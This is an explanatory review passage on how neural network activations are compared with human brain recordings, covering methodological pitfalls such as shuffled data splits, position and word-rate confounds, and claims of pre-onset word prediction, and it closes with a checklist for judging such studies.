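The latencies are about 60 milliseconds too long because the marker in the recording came before the image appeared. This delay is the same for every layer, so it does not affect the order.

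Tan and Deng estimated the lower bound of the noise ceiling as the average correlation between one participant's distances and the mean distances of all the others. Between 150 and 500 milliseconds, the best network reached 51% of that bound, and a simple measure of oriented edges reached 36%, about as much as most of the networks. A network whose layers are in the right order can therefore still miss much of what people's brain responses have in common.

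Agreement between people can also come from the design of the experiment. Every participant saw the same 28 scenes in one block and the other 28 in a second block (one scene was missing from the published images). Anything that differed between the blocks, such as tiredness, could therefore make the two sets of scenes differ in a similar way in everyone's recordings. Before the researchers corrected for this, a list that recorded only which block each scene belonged to reached 78% of the lower bound, which would have been higher than any network's score. After they subtracted the average response in each block, the list's correlation with the brain data was −0.01.

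The other three studies all used the same recordings as Baghel and colleagues, so they are not three independent tests. The images in that experiment followed each other rapidly, so the late response to one image overlaps with the early response to the next, which adds noise at long lags.

Baghel and colleagues fitted encoding models to every layer of six convolutional networks and two transformers. The best layer of each network predicted the brain signal most accurately between 60 and 150 milliseconds, and in the convolutional networks this was always an early or intermediate layer. The deepest convolutional layers predicted the signal less well throughout, but deep transformer layers still predicted it fairly well after 200 milliseconds. An analysis that finds only the single best lag for each layer could miss this difference in how long the match lasts.

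Their results also depend on which activations the analyst saves. An image transformer divides a picture into patches and keeps a vector for each one, plus a summary vector for the whole picture. The best score for DINOv2, one of the transformers, was 0.448 with only the summary vector and 0.660 with all the patch vectors added. Part of the gain may come from giving the regression many more inputs, but with the summary vector alone, the transformer would have looked much less similar to the brain than the convolutional networks.

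Xiao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Do Models See in Line with Human Vision?*, tested 32 models, most of which process both images and text. They report that the match with EEG was strongest in layers 8 to 16, between 100 and 300 milliseconds. This does not show that layer 16 matches later activity than layer 8. Layer numbers also aren't directly comparable across models, since layer 12 may be the last layer of one model and a quarter of the way through another.

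Jin, Song and Liu (2026), in *RPA*, reversed the usual direction by predicting each layer's activations from the EEG, and found little sign of a sequence. Of 14 layers from seven image networks, most were easiest to predict from the window centred on 170 milliseconds, and prediction peaked between 110 and 230 milliseconds for all of them.

The design could hardly have revealed a fine sequence of peaks. Each window was 100 milliseconds long and started 60 milliseconds after the previous one, so there were only three possible peaks in that range, at 110, 170 and 230 milliseconds. A layer that peaked at 150 and one that peaked at 190 could both have been recorded as peaking at 170. Jin and colleagues also chose the two layers from each network that worked best for identifying images from EEG. In their measurements at six depths, the final layer was never among a network's best two, so the selection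 probably left out the deepest layers.

Layers may also peak together because the recording contains the most information about images in general at that moment, as in the example where both layers scored highest at 100 milliseconds. A better test would correct for the ceiling at each moment and include layers from the whole depth of each network. Until then, the result is weak evidence against a sequence, but it does show that many layers can predict the signal well without differing in their timing.

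### Comparisons that do not pair layers with moments

Some researchers compare time courses without assuming that a layer corresponds to a moment in the brain. *Encoding of speech in convolutional layers and the brain stem based on language experience* (Beguš, Zhou and Zhao, 2023) uses a convolutional network for sound, whose hidden layers keep a time axis. The researchers averaged the activations of all the filters in a layer at each point in time, much as an EEG electrode sums the activity of many neurons. They compared the resulting wave directly with the brainstem's response to the same speech sound, measuring when peaks occurred in each wave and how this timing differed with the language that the listeners or networks had learned. They found substantial similarities in the peak times. Because the method does not fit a regression, the match cannot come from adjusting weights, but averaging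 all the filters can hide responses that cancel out.

In *Meaning in brains and machines*, Lindborg and Rabovsky (2021) measured how much a language model's internal activations changed with each new word, giving one number per word. They compared this number with the N400, the EEG response to badly fitting words, and found that it reflected the N400 only partly. The comparison is across input words, so it shows which words cause large changes but not how the response develops in the milliseconds after each word.

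Desbordes, Lakretz and colleagues (2023), in *Dimensionality and Ramping*, compared how many dimensions activity occupies in language models and in the brain. They reasoned that this number should grow over a sentence as the meanings of its words combine. They gave language models and 11 people ordinary sentences and matched sentences made of invented words, and recorded the people's brain activity with MEG and with electrodes inside the skull. Activity occupied more dimensions for the meaningful sentences in both the models and the brain. The invented words are an important control, because the number of dimensions could also grow simply as more words are processed. However, the models and the brain could both use more dimensions for meaningful sentences and still represent those sentences quite differently.

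## Limits of comparing networks with brain recordings

A network's activations can predict a brain recording well for reasons that have little to do with how either one processes language. Some accurate predictions result from how researchers split their data into training and test sets, and others from simple properties of the text, such as how many words a person hears per second. Even when researchers rule out these explanations, a match can be interpreted in several ways.

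### Neighbouring samples in the training and test sets

Brain signals change gradually, so each sample resembles its neighbours. Suppose neighbouring samples have a correlation of 0.9, and an analyst uses a shuffled split, in which a random fifth of the samples become the test set. About 96% of the test samples then have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set. By copying the nearest training sample, the analyst can predict the test data with a correlation of about 0.9 without using the text or a network.

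A contiguous split holds out an unbroken stretch of the recording, such as a whole passage or story. This removes most of the advantage, although samples at the edges of the stretch still have close neighbours in the training set. If the correlation between two samples is multiplied by 0.9 for each step between them, copying the nearest training sample would still score about 0.18 on average over test stretches of 100 samples. Excluding the 20 samples on each side of the stretch from training would reduce this to about 0.02.

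A regression on network activations can unintentionally benefit from shuffling sentences before splitting them into training and test sets. Sentences from the same passage tend to produce similar activations, and the regression predicts similar brain signals for similar activations. If sentences 1 and 3 of a passage are in the training set, the prediction for sentence 2 tends to fall between the brain responses to those two.

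Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains*, measured how much this matters in three well-known datasets.

| Dataset | Recording | What people read or heard | Samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pereira2018 | fMRI, 10 people | Short passages, one sentence at a time | 627 sentences |
| Fedorenko2016 | ECoG, 5 people | 52 separate sentences of 8 words | 416 words |
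| Blank2014 | fMRI, 5 people | 8 stories | 1,317 scans |

Schrimpf and colleagues had used the same datasets, with shuffled train-test splits, in an influential 2021 comparison of 43 models. They reported that GPT-2 XL predicted brain activity best, that models better at predicting the next word also predicted brain activity better, and that even untrained transformers did surprisingly well.

For comparison, Hadidi and colleagues built a set of features that records which sentences are close together but nothing about what they say. Each sentence has its own column, which the researchers blurred across neighbouring sentences from the same passage. For example, the second sentence of a four-sentence passage might have the values 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 and 0 in that passage's four columns and zeros everywhere else. The researchers tried 48 amounts of blurring, to match the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL from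 which they could pick the best.

With shuffled splits, these features predicted the recordings about as well as GPT-2 XL or better in all three datasets. They accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in Pereira2018, more than half in Fedorenko2016 and nearly all of it in Blank2014. With contiguous splits, they score zero by design, because the columns for a held-out passage contain only zeros during training. GPT-2 XL's scores also fell but stayed above zero. The p-values were the smallest possible for the 10 people in Pereira2018 and the 5 in Fedorenko2016, so GPT-2 XL must have scored above zero for each of them.

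Shuffled splits raise all the scores and can also change which layers appear to match the brain best. In Pereira2018, the early and late layers of GPT-2 XL scored highest with shuffled splits, while the middle layers scored highest with contiguous ones. The correlation between the two layer profiles was between −0.60 and −0.86, depending on how the researchers combined the tokens of a sentence. In Fedorenko2016, the profiles were more alike, with correlations of 0.52 to 0.61. Hadidi and colleagues list the study of layers and lags by Goldstein, Ham and colleagues among those with contiguous splits, so shuffling does not affect its results.

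Several of the 2021 findings also disappeared with contiguous splits. Among models that use context, those better at predicting the next word were no longer better at predicting brain recordings. Transformers that process text in one direction no longer had a consistent advantage over those that process it in both, or over recurrent networks.

Part of that advantage came from how researchers summarised a sentence. When an fMRI dataset has one sample per sentence, researchers need one vector per sentence from the network, and they usually take its state at the last token. With the last-token state, 51.1% of comparisons in Pereira2018 significantly favoured one-directional transformers over bidirectional ones, even with contiguous splits. The share fell below 10% with the average or sum over all tokens.

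Random splits are reasonable when the samples are unrelated. For example, *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026), which compares language and code models, keeps whole contexts, stories or sentences together in the three datasets above, but splits a fourth dataset at random because it consists of 1,000 separate sentences.

When several people hear the same story, a random split of their recordings can put one person's response to a sentence in the training set and another person's response to it in the test set. *What Are We Actually Decoding?* (2026) therefore keeps all recordings of the same stretch of speech in the same set. It also cuts every recording to three seconds, because a program meant to identify a sentence from brain activity could otherwise identify it from the recording's length.

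### Position and word rate

Splitting the data into contiguous blocks does not control for simple properties that the training and test passages share. A person who hears more words in two seconds will probably show a larger response, and activity may rise or fall in the same way over every sentence. A network's activations also reflect these properties, so they can predict the recording even if the brain and the network have nothing else in common.

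Hadidi and colleagues tested this with features for position and word rate. For Pereira2018 they used a sentence's place in its passage and its number of words, and for Blank2014 the time since the story began and the number of words per scan. In Fedorenko2016, people read one word at a time, so only its place in the sentence was needed. The researchers then calculated how much of the network's success these features could account for:

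share accounted for = 1 − (R²_both − R²_simple) / R²_network

R² is the share of variance that a regression explains in new data. Suppose the simple features explain 10%, the network 8%, and both together 11%. The network adds 1 point to the simple features, which is an eighth of its own 8 points, so the simple features account for 87.5% of what it explains. (The published formula also has a step for negative values, but it takes a minimum where the description calls for a maximum. As printed, the result could never be below 100%.)

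Position accounted for more than 80% of the variance that GPT-2 XL explained in Fedorenko2016. Position and word rate together accounted for nearly all of it in Blank2014, and position, word rate and GloVe vectors accounted for more than 85% in Pereira2018. Adding GPT-2 XL to these features significantly improved predictions in about 3.4% of voxels in Pereira2018, about 4.7% of electrodes in Fedorenko2016, and none of the regions in Blank2014.

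For an untrained GPT-2 XL, position and word rate accounted for more than 98% of the score in every dataset. Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues (2024) explain in *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* how a network with random weights can contain this information. Its nonlinear step turns inputs that average zero into outputs with a positive average. If each token adds 0.1 to a unit on average, the sum over a sentence is about 1 for 10 tokens and 2 for 20, so the sum increases with sentence length. GPT-2 also adds a fixed vector for each position, and these vectors differ even before training. The scores of untrained transformers are therefore poor evidence that the architecture itself resembles the brain.

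*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) also reports that positional information is key to the match with brain data. Some models still scored well without their position vectors, perhaps because they can infer position from the text.

For trained networks, the overlap with position is harder to interpret. In Fedorenko2016, activity at many electrodes rises over the course of a sentence, and the researchers who first reported this attributed it to the reader building up the sentence's meaning. If they are right, a word's position predicts the signal because meaning accumulates with each word. Because of the overlap, the dataset cannot show whether position alone or accumulating meaning explains the signal, as Hadidi and colleagues also point out.

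The comparison may also put large networks at a disadvantage. In Fedorenko2016, the position features consist of nine numbers, while a layer of GPT-2 XL has 1,600 units. The dataset has only 416 words and the data are noisy, so a regression on 1,600 units may miss a relationship that exists. In Blank2014, GPT-2 XL explained so little variance that the share of it accounted for by other features is unstable.

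### How far the criticism reaches

Samuel Nastase reviewed the preprint in *Open reviews* (2025). He calls it "unequivocally correct" about certain errors of method but worries that readers will use it to dismiss the whole field. He lists many studies that used contiguous splits or separate test stories, several of which he co-authored. He also points out that the link between next-word prediction and brain scores has appeared in larger datasets, such as one with fMRI from 100 people and MEG from 95.

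Nastase also questions the three datasets. Two use short, isolated texts, which may give a language model little chance to use context. All the analyses cover only brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of invented words. An area can pass that test by responding strongly to every sentence, but an encoding model needs responses that differ between sentences. Other areas might therefore show a larger advantage for language models.

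The published article is more cautious than the preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*. The preprint's abstract attributes the interesting connections in the three datasets "largely" to fragile methods and overlooked confounds, while the article says that "some apparent alignment" arose this way. The article limits its conclusions to these datasets and says its results do not mean the whole field has failed. Hadidi and colleagues reviewed 28 studies on other datasets and found that only one used shuffled splits.

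The problem can still be hard for readers to spot. Hadidi and colleagues found eight studies with shuffled splits, only one of which clearly reported the shuffling.

### Brain activity before a word begins

Similar doubts apply to the claim that recordings show the brain predicting the next word. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) used the podcast recordings that Goldstein, Ham and colleagues later used to compare layers and lags. They found that a word's GloVe vector predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before the word began, and that GPT-2 activations predicted it up to 4 seconds before.

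People can predict some words. When 50 other people guessed each word of the podcast from the words before it, they were right 28% of the time on average. It is a separate question whether the recordings show such predictions in people who are simply listening.

Relationships between neighbouring words could also explain why a word's vector predicts brain activity recorded just before that word. In "He fished from the bank", the activity just before "bank" is partly a response to "the". Nouns often follow "the", so a vector that identifies "bank" as a noun also carries information about the previous word. Suppose the previous word's vector predicts the response to that word with a correlation of 0.3, and the vectors of neighbouring words have a correlation of 0.5. In a simple case, the current word's vector will then predict the earlier response with a correlation of about 0.15, even if the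 brain does not predict upcoming words.

To try to rule this out, Goldstein and colleagues removed the previous word's information from each GloVe vector. In a separate test, they gave each word an arbitrary vector that carried only the word's identity, and removed pairs of words that occurred more than once. The effect remained in both cases.

Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, tested whether such corrections work. They first found the same effect in two sets of MEG recordings, one with three people who each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories and one with 27 people who listened for an hour. They then repeated the analysis with the sound of the speech in place of the brain signal. A word's vector still predicted the sound before the word began, even though a sound recording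 cannot predict anything.

In natural speech, the match before onset was also better for predictable words, which Goldstein and colleagues had treated as a second sign of prediction. In the one-hour dataset, which used computer-generated speech, this difference was missing from both the sound and the brain recordings. This suggests that the pattern in the brain data follows the pattern in the speech.

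Removing information about the previous word from each word's vector did not solve the problem. The corrected vectors no longer predicted the previous word's vector, but they still predicted the earlier sound. As long as a vector identifies its word, a regression can relearn which sounds usually come before that word. The same happened with the podcast that Goldstein and colleagues had used.

Schönmann and colleagues propose that brain activity before a word should count as evidence of prediction only if the word's vector predicts that activity better than it predicts a passive signal such as sound. This comparison has to allow for noise. If the vector predicts the sound with a correlation of 0.2, and the brain recording is a noisy copy of that sound with a noise ceiling of 0.3, the expected correlation for the recording is 0.06. A correlation of 0.08 would exceed this passive baseline even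 though it is below 0.2, but it would not prove prediction, because the brain could passively retain information about earlier words that the sound features miss.

Azizpour and colleagues used the ten-hour MEG recordings and the podcast recordings to test whether activity before a word resembles the later response to it. They removed information about the eight preceding words from each vector, and later also removed repeated word pairs, but the vectors still predicted activity before the word began. They then applied temporal generalisation to their encoding models. A model trained on activity about 300 milliseconds after the word began predicted activity before the word only in a narrow period just before onset. This overlap disappeared when they removed from the earlier activity everything they could predict from the later activity, but the vectors still predicted the remaining activity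 before the word.

They also added the next word's vector to a model of the response to the current word. This improved the predictions only from about 250 milliseconds after the current word began, when the next word had usually started. Adding the previous word's vector improved them throughout. The recordings therefore contained clear traces of past words but no sign of an upcoming word in the form the brain uses after hearing it.

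All three groups agree that a word's vector predicts brain activity before the word begins, and that the effect remains after the usual corrections. They disagree about what this means. Goldstein and colleagues think it supports the view that the brain predicts upcoming words. Azizpour and colleagues take it to mean that correlations between neighbouring vectors are not the cause, but they reject prediction in the sense of activating the next word's code early. Schönmann and colleagues argue that it is weak evidence about the cause, because the match with the speech sound also remains after the same corrections.

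The temporal generalisation result does not rule out every kind of prediction, because the brain could represent an expected word differently from one it has heard. Azizpour and colleagues also found that the code keeps changing after a word begins, so an early prediction would not have to match any single later code.

Goldstein and colleagues also analysed words that GPT-2 predicted wrongly. Before such a word began, the vector of the wrong guess predicted brain activity, and after it began, the vector of the actual word did. This result is harder to dismiss, because the listener never heard the guessed word. But the guess fits the preceding words, so its vector also contains information about them, probably more than a surprising word's vector does. Repeating the comparison with the speech sound in place of brain activity would show whether this information is enough to explain the result.

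### What a sound match would establish

Even if a match survives all these controls, a brain recording differs from an activation because an electrode or scanner measures the combined activity of many cells. If half the cells near an electrode respond to "bank" as a riverbank and the other half to "bank" as a financial bank, their total activity may be the same for both meanings. Distinguishing the meanings would then not help a layer predict the electrode's signal, even though the cells themselves distinguish them.

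The recordings also have physical delays that networks lack. In Blank2014, each scan covers two seconds, and Hadidi and colleagues matched each scan with words from about four seconds earlier. No analysis of such data can reveal the order of steps that take a tenth of a second. EEG, MEG and ECoG have the necessary resolution, but a later response does not necessarily reflect a later processing step. Suppose two brain areas receive the same input at the same time, and one averages it over the last 100 milliseconds and the other over the last 400. Their responses to a brief sound will be centred 50 and 200 milliseconds after it, even though neither area sends signals to the other.

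Deeper layers often have longer integration windows, so they may best match slower brain areas. Deeper layers would then match later brain activity even if the brain and the network did not share a sequence of steps. To test this, an analyst could compare layers with similar windows at different depths, or add slowly changing features that do not come from a network.

A transformer can process words in parallel, whereas a brain's responses to successive words overlap in time. In the recordings Azizpour and colleagues used, a new word began about every 235 milliseconds, so the signal 400 milliseconds after a word begins usually also contains part of the response to the next word.

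*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* compared 17 language models with brain recordings from people listening to ten hours of an audiobook. In both transformers and recurrent models, early layers best matched early brain responses, and deeper layers best matched later ones. This order depended on the size of the model and the amount of context. Transformers and recurrent models use earlier words in very different ways, so finding the same order in both cannot show which is closer to what the brain does.

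### Models that predict equally well

Encoding models are especially poor at distinguishing networks that compute in different ways, because a regression can recombine a network's units freely. Suppose one network has activations a and b, and another has a + b and a − b. Any weighted sum of the first pair can also be written as a weighted sum of the second, so ordinary regression gives both networks the same score, even if they compute their activations differently.

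The scores did little to distinguish between models on the three datasets that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed. With contiguous splits, recurrent networks and both types of transformer had similar scores, and a model that did relatively well on one dataset did not reliably do well on another.

One remedy is to use several scores. In *Only Brains Align with Brains*, Höfling and colleagues (2026) compared patterns of alignment across several regions of the human visual cortex. Models that seemed equivalent when judged by one region differed sharply in these patterns. For example, two models might both score 0.5 in one region, but in two other regions the first might score 0.4 and 0.1 and the second 0.1 and 0.4. Höfling and colleagues conclude that an ordinary alignment score may be enough to choose a useful tool for predicting brain activity, but that a claim about shared computation needs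 stronger evidence.

*Back to the Feature* raises a similar objection for language. A single score shows that a model's activations match the brain, but not which dimensions of those activations are responsible. Two models could get the same score from entirely different information, such as word frequency in one and grammar in the other. As with the microprocessor, an accurate description of a system's activity can explain little about how the system works.

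### What comparisons are useful for

A model can be useful for studying the brain without working like one. Static word vectors scored consistently below models that use context in all three datasets that Hadidi and colleagues reanalysed, even with contiguous splits. In the podcast recordings, GPT-2's activations significantly predicted activity at 208 electrodes in the left hemisphere, including 71 where GloVe's static vectors did not. Many of these 71 were in areas that combine information over long periods.

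Goldstein and colleagues also ran a control in which they swapped GPT-2's activations between different occurrences of the same word, so that "monkey" in one sentence received the activations for "monkey" in another. The scores fell substantially, so word identity alone cannot explain the match, although part of the drop could still come from position or neighbouring words.

The same models can help read information from brain activity. Goldstein and colleagues trained a network to identify words from the recordings, and its average AUC was 0.74 with GPT-2's activations and 0.68 with GloVe. Such a network is useful if it works on new recordings, even if GPT-2 does not process language as people do.

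Researchers can also change how well a model matches the brain and see what else changes. Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained language models to predict brain activity poorly while remaining good at modelling text. When tested on more than 200 tasks covering meaning, grammar, discourse, reasoning and word structure, these models did worse than closely matched models that remained aligned with the brain.

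This is stronger evidence than a correlation across existing models, which differ in many ways at once, but it does not show that language ability depends on computing the way the brain does. Brain activity reflects word meaning and grammar, so training a model to predict it poorly may remove or distort information about both, which could harm performance in any kind of system. A helpful control would be to train models to predict some other signal poorly, such as human ratings of word meaning, and compare the loss in performance.

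In *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (2026), Toneva argues for more experiments in which researchers alter AI models and observe the effects, much as biologists do with laboratory animals. She writes that researchers can do this even though nobody built the models to explain the brain.

### Checks for a published comparison

1. **Test data.** Look for whole passages or stories in the test set, with a gap around any stretch taken from a continuous recording. If the paper does not describe the split, its scores are hard to interpret.
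2. **Simple features.** See how well position, word rate, sound and static word vectors predict the recording, and how much the network adds to them.
3. **Matched controls.** *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) lists several, including random features with as many dimensions as the network's. Another shifts the recording in time relative to the text, which preserves its slow changes but breaks its link to the words.
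4. **Choice of layer.** Check that the researchers chose the best layer on different data from the data they report, and that the result does not depend on how they combined tokens.
5. **Timing.** For an effect before a word begins, look for the same analysis on the speech sound. For an order of layers, look for a test across people that does not count similar layers as independent.
6. **Other models.** If a very different network predicts the recording equally well, the score cannot support a claim about the first network's design.
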